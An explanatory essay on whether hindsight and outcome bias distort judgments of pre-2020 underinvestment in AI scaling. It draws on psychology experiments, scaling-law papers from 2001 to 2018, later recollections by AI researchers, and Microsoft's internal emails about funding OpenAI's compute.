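# Hindsight Bias in Judging the Returns to AI Scaling

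## What hindsight bias is and what is claimed about AI scaling

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning its outcome. Psychologists have found it in judgments of doctors, managers, generals and football teams. It also bears on a dispute about the recent history of artificial intelligence. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI trained three language models, GPT-1 to GPT-3, each much larger than the one before. GPT-3 could do many tasks that nobody had trained it to do, and its successors became the basis of ChatGPT and a large industry. Many people now find it obvious that larger models would succeed, but they disagree about how much of this anyone could have known in 2018.

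Scaling means training a model with more parameters, data and computing power while changing the method little, as OpenAI did. One side of the dispute holds that companies and governments plainly underinvested in scaling before 2020, spending less than the expected return justified on the evidence they had. Much of the case comes from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern Branwen published soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at roughly $5 million, which was a lot for a machine learning project but very little compared with the budgets of armies, governments or large firms. On the same reckoning, perhaps $10 million to $100 million would buy models several times larger again, and Branwen mocked the researchers who thought such sums absurd. The scaling hypothesis itself is the stronger belief that scaling simple neural networks is enough, or nearly enough,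 to produce general intelligence.

The other side answers that this reads a known outcome back into a time when nobody knew it. Some of the best evidence for that answer comes from Branwen, who admitted to being surprised by GPT-3. Results from large models at several other companies had suggested to Branwen that the gains were shrinking and that spending on anything above 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. If such a sympathetic observer expected that, it is hard to blame an investor who had never heard of the scaling hypothesis. Branwen also raised the question at issue, in the discussion under *Are we in an AI overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, by asking whether the doubters had been "wrong for the right reasons", like the Greeks who had excellent grounds for denying that the earth goes round the sun.

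The answer matters for government planning as well as for investors' reputations. *Are We in an AI Overhang*, the post by Jones that started that discussion, defines an overhang as a period in which people could build a far more powerful system but do not, because nobody has realized that it is possible. Once somebody realizes it, ability jumps. Whether such jumps are likely is one of the main disagreements between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk whose debate the blogger Scott Alexander summarized in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects this partly because AI companies want useful products, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, somebody will already have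 made it. Yudkowsky expects sharper breaks, like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. Governments would have time to test weaker systems and prepare if Christiano is right, but little warning if Yudkowsky is.

The years before 2020 look like a test of Christiano's premise. If competing firms failed for years to pursue a large and visible gain, they may do so again, and a late rush of investment could then cause a sudden jump in progress. If no sensible investor could have counted on the gain, the premise still holds, since it concerns gains that firms can see. Progress might still not be smooth, because a gain that nobody foresees can also arrive suddenly. Showing that investors in 2018 acted reasonably would therefore settle only part of the argument about the pace of progress.

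### Training, loss and perplexity

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers collect a large body of writing, mostly from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. It repeats this over billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, since the next token is the right answer.

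A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which was about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one in twenty every time, its loss is ln 20, or about 3.0, and its perplexity is 20, the same as for a uniform guess among twenty words. If training raises the probability to one in ten, the loss falls to 2.3 and the perplexity to 10. Neither number directly measures whether the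 model can do the things people care about, such as translating a letter or adding two figures, which researchers call downstream tasks.

In June 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the network design that all the GPT models use. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018 and GPT-2 in February 2019. In January 2020 its researchers published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. By Branwen's account, other researchers showed remarkably little interest in it. Outside programmers began to use it that summer. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022.

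### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an episode they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. The account came with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence stating that a particular one of the outcomes had happened, so three of those four groups got a false ending. Everybody then estimated how likely each outcome had been, going by the information in the passage. These are the average estimates for the Gurka war, with 20 students in each group:

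| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four episodes. In all 24, students gave the reported outcome a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Very few called it certain. Being told an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and raised the odds of unlikely outcomes by a larger factor than those of likely ones.

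The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won gave it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 4.11. The same thing can easily happen with AI research. Early papers in which larger models did better now look like signs that scaling would work, and the many papers that suggested other directions are forgotten.

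In a second experiment, 80 students read the endings but had to answer as they would have without them. The gain shrank only to 9.2 points, and the difference from the first experiment could be chance. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending. Those who had read an ending overestimated the probability the other students gave it by 8.7 points. Of the three tasks, this one is closest to judging what an investor should have thought in 2018. Fischhoff also described a study in which people estimated the probabilities of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked to recall their estimates up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. For the same reason, a researcher's memory of having expected GPT-3 is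 weak evidence that they did.

Some of the shift may be reasonable. Fischhoff acknowledged that someone who learns of a Gurka victory may also learn something about mountain warfare. GPT-3 likewise taught everybody something about neural networks, and a company planning its next model should use that knowledge. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, Roese and Vohs (2012) write that later knowledge is useful for present and future decisions but misleads people when they use it to judge someone who did not have it.

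Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that a typical person who knows the outcome scores higher than about 65 percent of those who do not. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17. They called it small, but it is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, close to the 2004 estimate. Replications of Fischhoff's own work have had mixed results. The records in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* include a successful replication with 890 people and an effect of 0.60. They also include a failed one in Brazil by Seda and colleagues (2025), *Hindsight Bias*, with 431 people and an effect of only 0.12 when all comparisons were pooled. A related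 1977 experiment is closer to the case of AI because it asked about the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists a successful replication of it with 608 people and an effect of 0.40.

The bias is probably real and of moderate size. On these figures, it would make a 30 percent chance look like roughly 40 percent, but it would not by itself make a long shot look certain. The bias may be stronger for AI scaling, because the students read about obscure episodes in which they had no stake and which they had not spent years hearing retold. Roese and Vohs also report that the better and simpler the causal story, the stronger the bias, and the story that AI models got smarter because they were made bigger is very simple.

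### Outcome bias

People can also misjudge a decision when they know the exact odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to grade a set of medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8 percent of patients. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the stated risk was the same. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias, which means judging the quality of a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker knew. Seven of the eight students questioned afterwards said that outcomes should not count, yet all seven had shown the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues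 (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and found large effects, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could remember an earlier grade and repeat it.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to the position of a company that passed up scaling. A man is offered either $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300, and he takes the $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won, although he had made the same choice for the same reasons. People who now judge a 2018 decision to turn down a large language model know that the gamble would have won, and unlike the students, they must also guess at the odds. Hindsight bias and outcome bias then both make the decision look worse.

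Baron and Hershey point out that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If a judge knows less than the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. Outsiders have not seen all the internal experiments available to Google's managers in 2018, so some suspicion is reasonable until the documents show what evidence the managers had.

### What reduces the bias

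Fischhoff's review of the field, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), found that warning people about hindsight bias had no discernible effect, and cautiously suggested that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might do better. Roese and Vohs are more hopeful about asking people to explain how other outcomes could have happened. In a 1988 study they describe, physicians who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less hindsight bias, though still some. The technique seems to work with no more than two or three alternatives, because people who have to invent ten find it hard and take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable.

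In the 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not show smaller effects than the others, though combining different techniques may hide one that works. Expertise does not dependably protect against the bias either. The 1991 meta-analysis linked it to less bias, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relation. It is safest to rely as little as possible on anyone's present sense of what was obvious, and to consult dated papers, budgets, emails and forecasts.

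### Three links from lower loss to profit

An investor who expected a profit from scaling in 2018 had to believe at least three things: that loss would keep falling as models grew, that lower loss would bring useful abilities, and that those abilities would bring revenue the investor could keep. Any of these could have proved false. For example, rivals might have copied useful models so quickly that prices fell to cost, which would have been good for the public but bad for whoever had paid for the research.

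Suppose the investor gave each link a 50 percent chance of holding if the links before it held. The chance of the whole chain was then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Someone looking back knows that loss fell, the abilities came and the revenue followed, so each link and the whole chain look certain. Even if hindsight raises each link only by Fischhoff's average of 10.8 points, to 60.8 percent, the chain rises to about 22.5 percent, nearly double the original figure. A one-in-eight chance can still be an excellent bet if the prize is large enough, so the investor cannot use the low chance as an excuse. But evidence for one link cannot replace evidence for the others, so a researcher who correctly predicted the loss of a larger model had not thereby predicted that anyone would pay for it.

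People can also make the opposite mistake, excusing a real error by dismissing every criticism of it as hindsight. Roese and Vohs write that after a failure under their own control, people tend to say "I never could have seen it coming", which clears them of blame, while bystanders to a defeat like to say they knew it all along. The same motives could lead executives who declined to fund large models to find the outcome unforeseeable, and commentators who risked nothing to find it obvious.

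The record gives some support to each. OpenAI forecast that the gains from scale would continue, and in the discussion under Jones's post Branwen argued that Google's researchers could have done the same work but did not believe in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did. So some people drew the right conclusion in time. But almost any theory has a few believers, and people remember the ones whose theory came true. The fact that they were right does not show that others should have agreed with them. To show that, a critic would have to point to the evidence the believers had, such as a published result that the people who turned scaling down had read and had no good answer to. A critic who can do so is making an ordinary criticism, which cannot be dismissed as hindsight.

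## Up to 2018: evidence that more data and larger models helped

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill describe trying to improve a grammar checker in limited time. They first trained ordinary algorithms on far more text, before trying to invent a new algorithm or give existing ones richer information about each sentence.

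Banko and Brill trained four simple learning algorithms to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Most language researchers at the time trained their programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, literature and other prose, and trained the algorithms on larger and larger portions of it. Each tenfold increase in text brought a roughly equal gain in accuracy, and no algorithm was close to leveling off at the amounts of text that researchers normally used. On "among" and "between", accuracy rose from 81.8 percent with a million words to 90.2 percent with a billion, so the thousandfold increase in text removed a little under half of the errors.

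Banko and Brill suggested that their field should spend more on collecting data and less on comparing algorithms with small amounts of it. They also explained that this advice might not apply widely, because their task needed no human labeling. Any well-edited text already contains the right choice between "then" and "than". Most language tasks of the time needed examples labeled by hand, which was impractical for a billion words. When Banko and Brill used the algorithms to label new text, accuracy rose for a while and then fell. Next-word prediction also needs no human labeling, and it covers the whole language instead of ten sets of easily confused words.

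In 2006 Antal van den Bosch of Tilburg University found similar gains in predicting words. He trained a word predictor on up to 30 million words of news, and its accuracy rose steadily each time he multiplied the amount of data. The fully trained program correctly guessed 42.2 percent of next words in news reports but only 12.6 percent in fiction. More data had made it better at predicting text like its training data, but that was far from general ability.

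Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google (2007) went much further, training language models for translation on as many as 2 trillion tokens. The models were tables of n-grams (short sequences of words), and the largest held 300 billion of them. A translation program used the table to pick the candidate sentence that read most like real English. The team also introduced Stupid Backoff, a deliberately crude way of handling word sequences missing from the table, which came close to the quality of a more careful method. Schwenk and Koehn (2008), in *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, wrote that it should come "as no surprise" that large language models had improved translation. They gained more than two points on BLEU, the standard scale for translation quality, by using a neural network to choose among candidate translations, so method mattered too.

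A well-read person could thus have known ten years before GPT-1 that more text made language models better and that better language models helped at least one product. But those models were tables of n-gram counts. Nobody expected a larger table to answer questions or write an essay, and the success of these tables gave no reason to think a neural network would do so.

### Lower perplexity and better products

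Speech recognition developers had tried the longest to turn lower perplexity into improvements customers would notice. A speech recognizer uses a language model to choose between phrases that sound alike. Its makers judge it by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, reported that perplexity often correlated poorly with word error rate. In experiments from 2001, a combination of the best techniques lowered perplexity by 38 percent on a large body of text but reduced word errors by only 8.9 percent. The recognizer also uses the sound, so a better guess about the next word makes no difference where the speech was already clear.

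Google's results with voice search were more encouraging, but the gains were limited. In *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, a set of slides from April 2017, Google's Ciprian Chelba answered "Is Bigger Better?" with a capitalized yes. Perplexity fell from 190 to 108 as the model grew from 15 million n-grams to 12.7 billion and used longer sequences. Word error rate fell along with perplexity as the model grew, provided the vocabulary and training data stayed the same. But the error rate stayed between 17 and 20.5 percent over the whole range of sizes, so making the model thousands of times larger removed at most about a sixth of the errors. Chelba also warned that adding data and size "becomes unproductive after a while."

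The same slides compared a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, with a good n-gram model. Trained on 10 billion words of search queries, the network had a perplexity of 111.1, slightly better than the n-gram model's 114.5. With 100 billion words, the n-gram model improved to 87.9 and the network only to 101.0. But the n-gram model had also grown from 4.1 billion to 24.5 billion parameters, while the network had stayed at 4.1 billion, so the test gave little evidence of how a larger network would have done. Someone who overlooked this difference could easily have concluded that neural networks lose their lead with scale.

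An investor could reasonably have treated all this as evidence against the second of the three links, the one from lower loss to useful abilities. But the evidence came from systems in which the language model was one part with a narrow job, so it could not show what would happen if the model did the whole task itself.

### Images and speech

By 2015 researchers had good evidence that scale improved neural networks' performance on particular tasks. *Deep Speech 2*, published that December by Dario Amodei and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu, reported that its speech recognizer's word error rate fell by about 40 percent for every tenfold increase in training data.

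In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues trained image networks at Google on 300 million labeled images, roughly 300 times as many as in the usual ImageNet collection, and then adapted them to standard tasks such as finding objects in a photograph. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images, even though about a fifth of the labels were wrong, and larger networks made better use of the extra data. The gain was smaller on ImageNet itself, where accuracy rose from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. The results could be used to argue for more spending, because performance was still rising, or for hesitation, because 300 times the data had added less than two points on ImageNet.

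### Baidu's learning curves

The most thorough study of scaling before 2019 also came from Baidu. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) examined whether an engineer could predict how much a network would gain from more data before paying for that data. The experiments covered translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks.

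For each task, the researchers took a network design that had recently held the record and reproduced its results on a large dataset. They shuffled the dataset and cut it into pieces that roughly doubled in size, starting at about 0.1 percent of the whole and spanning two to three orders of magnitude. They searched for the best-performing network size for each piece, because a network that is too small stops improving as the data grows. They scored all the networks on the same held-out examples. In speech recognition, a network with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million kept improving for much longer.

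With the best network at each step, error followed a power law:

ε(*m*) = α*m*^β

Here ε is the error, *m* is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the task and the network, and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast error falls. On logarithmic axes, the equation is a straight line with slope β. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. The measured exponents lay between about −0.07 and −0.35, so error in real networks fell much more slowly with added data than the theory predicted.

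Better designs moved the line down without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same slope in word prediction. Changing the training procedure for a character-prediction model lowered its error by about 5 percent at every data size but barely changed the slope. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that made a real difference to the slope. Researchers were spending most of their effort on new designs. On this evidence, a new design gave a one-time gain, while more data kept lowering error for as long as the line stayed straight.

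The best network size also grew with the amount of data, though more slowly. In word prediction, the parameter count grew as the amount of text raised to the power of about 0.69, so the best network for ten times as much text had about five times as many parameters.

### What halving the error would cost

The same result could discourage anybody who did the arithmetic. Suppose a company wants to halve its error and must multiply its data by some number *k*. The power law requires *k*^β = ½, which gives *k* = 2^(1/|β|). An exponent of −0.5 would make that four times the data. The exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured give these figures:

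| Task | Exponent | Times more data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, measured by loss | −0.35 | 7 |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 |
| Predicting the next word | −0.07 | 20,000 |

Language did worst, and the last figure is very sensitive to the exponent. Some of the word models had a fitted exponent of −0.066, which would make the figure about 36,000. Hestness and colleagues drew the natural conclusion that language models would need significantly more data to become significantly more accurate. In 2018, this paper gave a manager choosing between image recognition and text prediction a good argument for image recognition.

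Even these figures apply only to the reducible part of the error. Hestness and colleagues expected most real tasks to have a floor that no amount of data would remove, because some labels are wrong and some questions have no certain answer, such as which word a novelist will write next. If a model has a loss of 4.0 and the floor is 2.0, halving the reducible part brings the loss only to 3.0. None of their four real tasks had reached its floor, which was good news but left nobody knowing where the floors were.

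A more optimistic reader could have objected that halving the loss is a very demanding standard for language. With an exponent of −0.07 and no floor, ten times the data lowers loss by about 15 percent. A loss of 4.0 would fall to 3.4, which cuts perplexity by nearly half, from about 55 to 30. In 2018 it was not clear whether the change in loss or the change in perplexity better reflected what a customer would notice.

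The data was also easier to obtain than the factor of 20,000 suggests. The word models had used up to 40 percent of a billion-word collection, and 20,000 times that is about 8 trillion words, only four times what Brants and colleagues had used in 2007. Compute was the harder problem. On the Baidu figures, the network would also have to be about 900 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so training would take nearly 20 million times as much compute. With chips doubling in power every two years and no other improvements, it would take almost half a century before the same budget could cover that.

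Predicting further gains also depended on the line staying straight. In the Baidu experiments, the word models began to drift above it once they used more than about a tenth of the collection, and the character models did so at about 2 percent. Carefully adjusting the training settings brought them most of the way back, and Hestness and colleagues took the drift as a sign that the settings needed adjustment. They were probably right, but a skeptic could have taken it as the start of diminishing returns. It was uncertain whether the line would continue for another factor of thousands, and OpenAI did not publish its own, longer lines for language models until 2020.

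Hestness and colleagues gave excellent evidence for the first link, that loss would keep falling, and an honest estimate of how slowly it would fall. They said much less about whether a language model with lower loss could do anything new.

### Language models in 2017 and 2018

The first good evidence came from OpenAI in April 2017. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, which took about a month on four GPUs. One of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favorable, even though the network was trained without sentiment labels. With a little labeled data added, the network scored 91.8 percent on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, beating the previous best of 90.2 percent.

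This "sentiment neuron" showed that a network could learn something useful about meaning as a by-product of prediction. OpenAI's announcement suggested that the effect might be general, and that very large networks trained to predict the next step might learn good representations of other kinds of data, including video. The experiment gave only limited support for this. It involved one network of one size, so it could not show that a larger one would learn more. The network also did less well on other kinds of text than on reviews, having been trained on millions of them.

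In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1, a Transformer with 117 million parameters trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. They then trained it a little more on labeled examples of each task. It improved on the best published results in nine of twelve tests, which included answering exam questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The same network could do many tasks with only small changes, and most of its training used no labels.

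OpenAI's public announcement of GPT-1 in June 2018 contained one of the clearest arguments for scaling published by then. OpenAI reported that as the model got better at prediction, it also got better at the downstream tasks. The company had used a single machine with eight GPUs and only a few thousand books, and noted that this left a lot of room for more compute and data. However, the correlation came from following one network through its training, and there was no second, larger model to compare it with. GPT-1 also still needed labeled examples for each task, and no result suggested that a model 1,500 times larger would learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

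In October 2018, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google compared several sizes of BERT, a Transformer trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. From the smallest version to the largest, perplexity on the hidden words fell from 5.84 to 3.23. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 77.9 to 86.6 percent. Accuracy at recognizing whether two sentences mean the same rose from 79.8 to 87.8 percent, although that task had only about 3,600 labeled examples. Machine learning researchers had long worried that a large network would memorize such a small set. Devlin and colleagues wrote that they believed they were the first to show that very large models brought large improvements on tasks with very little labeled data.

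BERT is probably the best evidence that a critic of 2018's investors could cite. As the model grew, its loss fell and its useful abilities improved, and language researchers knew about it within weeks. But BERT showed that method mattered too. Google made one version the same size as GPT-1 for comparison, and it scored over four points higher on average across a standard set of tasks, largely because it used context from both directions. A research manager could fairly have concluded that the next gain would come from another clever training task. The largest BERT had 340 million parameters, and GPT-3 would have more than 500 times as many.

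A well-read person would also have known how fast the largest projects were growing. In *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a more than 300,000-fold increase. At that rate, the nearly 20-million-fold increase worked out above, or about 24 doublings, would take seven years instead of almost fifty. But much of the growth came from companies buying more chips, and their budgets could not keep doubling every few months indefinitely.

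*AI and Compute* measured the compute used to train models and said little about how well they performed, but it did show that very large training runs were possible. Its biggest entry was AlphaGo Zero, a program trained to play the board game Go in 2017 by DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, GPT-3 later used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. So at least one company could have paid for the chips needed to train something close to GPT-3 in 2018, if its managers had thought that text deserved as much spending as Go.

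### Who expected it

Several people are reputed to have foreseen the returns to AI scaling. Some of the evidence that they did dates from the time, and some comes only from later interviews.

The oldest written claim comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1976 essay "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" argued that a shortage of computing power was holding AI back, according to an account on the blog New Savanna. In 1998, in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec estimated that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s. He made these predictions decades ahead, and their timing now looks good, but they concerned hardware. Moravec did not predict that the hardware would run a network trained to guess the next word, and an investor who accepted his whole argument in 1998 would still have had to guess which of dozens of research programs to fund. Branwen's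 essay praising the forecasts dates from after GPT-3, when it was easy to tell which of the old forecasters had been right.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, also published a forecast in a blog post on the last day of 2011. His probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028, and he said he was leaving an earlier prediction unchanged. In a 2023 interview he traced his reasoning, which rested on the growth of compute and data, back to about 2001. The post documents the dates he predicted, but the account of how far back his reasoning went depends on memory. Legg's forecast was about when human-level AI would arrive, so it was of limited use to someone deciding whether to fund a larger language model.

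In a recorded conference talk in December 2014, Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, said that a big enough dataset and a big enough neural network guaranteed success. He was presenting a translation system trained on pairs of sentences, and he tied the argument to things that a person can do in a fraction of a second. Few people would have made such a bold claim about scale at the time, though it concerned tasks for which somebody had already collected the right answers. The step to learning without labels appeared in print in 2017, in the sentiment neuron paper, which Sutskever co-wrote.

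A better-known remark of Sutskever's, "The models, they just want to learn," has weaker support. In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that Sutskever had said this to him shortly before OpenAI began in December 2015. Amodei was recalling a conversation from about eight years earlier. The remark fits what Sutskever was saying in public, and there is no particular reason to doubt Amodei's account, but it adds little to the 2014 recording.

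Amodei's own view is the hardest to assign a date to, because he has said the most about it afterward. In the same interview, he described how it formed between 2014 and 2017. At Baidu, he was asked to build the best speech recognizer he could, with plenty of data and GPUs, and he tried simple things such as adding layers and training for longer. The results improved consistently, but at first he thought this pattern was peculiar to speech. He then saw it in robotics and in Dota, a video game that OpenAI's programs learned to play. He told Patel that GPT-1 convinced him about language, because a model trained only to predict text turned out to be "halfway to everywhere". *Deep Speech 2*, which he co-authored, strongly supports the speech part of this account, since it reports the same pattern. *AI and Compute* documents his interest in compute.

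In 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, about "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. As he remembered it, he had argued that clever techniques mattered very little and that about seven things mattered a lot. The list he recalled, which is very close to what later worked, began with raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The fifth item was an objective that could keep scaling, such as predicting text or winning a game, and the last two concerned numerical stability.

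The document does not seem to be public, and its date is uncertain. Amodei said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and GPT-1 came out in June 2018. But he also said that Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* came out a couple of years after the document. The essay appeared in March 2019, which fits 2017 better. Perhaps he was thinking of the period when his colleagues were still working on GPT-1, since elsewhere in the interview he placed that work in 2017. The year matters because in 2017 he would have been predicting that language models would follow the pattern he had seen in speech and games, while in the second half of 2018 he could have drawn on GPT-1's results. By his own account, language models were only one of the things the document covered.

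Amodei also told Patel how confident he had been when he first saw the scaling results in 2019: "This was a 50/50 thing." He recalled claiming at the time that success was much more likely than other people thought. Fischhoff's experiments suggest that his memory may have inflated the figure, in which case his actual estimate was below 50%. By 2019 he had seen several years of unpublished experiments at two laboratories, whereas an outside investor at the end of 2018 had only the published papers.

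## 2016 to 2019: how Microsoft judged requests to fund OpenAI

Microsoft knew more about OpenAI than most investors did, because it supplied the laboratory's computers from late 2016. It declined to pay for much more computing in the winter of 2017–18, but invested $1 billion in July 2019. Its reasoning is better documented than that of any other investor from before GPT-3, because many of its executives' emails about the two decisions became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's mission as a nonprofit and Microsoft of helping them.

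### The 2016 discount

Amazon's cloud service was among the donors when OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft. According to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, Microsoft was courting OpenAI within months. At the time, Amazon was selling OpenAI $50 million worth of computing for $10 million. In August 2016, a Microsoft presentation listed the benefits of winning OpenAI over to Azure, Microsoft's own cloud service, including a reputation for leadership in AI, publicity for Azure's new GPUs, and customers among software developers and startups. Microsoft could gain all of these even if OpenAI's research never led to a product.

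Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, later wrote in an email quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of Azure services. These were probably the same deal, since the difference is $50 million. Microsoft expected to lose only $15 million, because computing cost it much less than the list price. OpenAI was on course to use up its three-year allowance in half the time.

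### The request of August 2017

In June 2017 Musk called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia GPUs, which OpenAI wanted for training programs to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. According to a court document quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Nadella agreed to provide more discounted computing, but GeekWire reports that Microsoft declined. Perhaps Nadella helped with the one-on-one version of the game, which OpenAI's program won on August 11, and the refusal concerned the larger project that followed.

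Later in August, Altman proposed that larger project, a joint effort to win at Dota with teams of five. He told Nadella that the result would be the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI. He thought it would need about $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices, of which OpenAI could pay only a small part. At the list price of $1.15 per GPU-hour that Microsoft's executives quoted, $300 million would have kept about 30,000 GPUs running continuously for a year.

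Jason Zander, one of Microsoft's cloud executives, was willing to go ahead with the deal if it broke even or lost little enough to count as marketing. He also saw some value in a huge order that would force Azure to expand. But he called the project a non-starter a few days later, when he had an estimate that it would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, ten times the loss the company had projected in 2016.

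Altman then proposed a cheaper deal in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox division and share its technology and intellectual property in return for more sponsorship of the Dota research. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the extra $35 million to $50 million in Azure credits. This refusal is harder to defend than the first, because the price had fallen by more than 80 percent and Microsoft would have received some rights to the work. However, Tanzer described the proposal as a way to bring reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to Microsoft's games, and it is unclear whether the rights would have covered other research.

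### The discussion of January 2018

Nadella raised the matter again on January 10, 2018. Musk was telling people that OpenAI was close to big breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a system that can do most economically useful work at least as well as a person. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any team at Microsoft or its partners. But he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). Microsoft was renting hardware to OpenAI at a discount and learning nothing from how OpenAI used it.

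Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI". He complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" and that the partnership had brought little publicity. He listed some developments that would change his mind but thought none of them likely. Harry Shum, who led AI research at Microsoft, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough. He described OpenAI's work as games and robots.

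Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, disliked the project's purpose. He had suggested to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman that they work on AI that extends human intellect instead of beating people at games, and had sensed little interest. Microsoft's publicity staff, following earlier guidance from Nadella, also opposed any promotion of machines beating humans.

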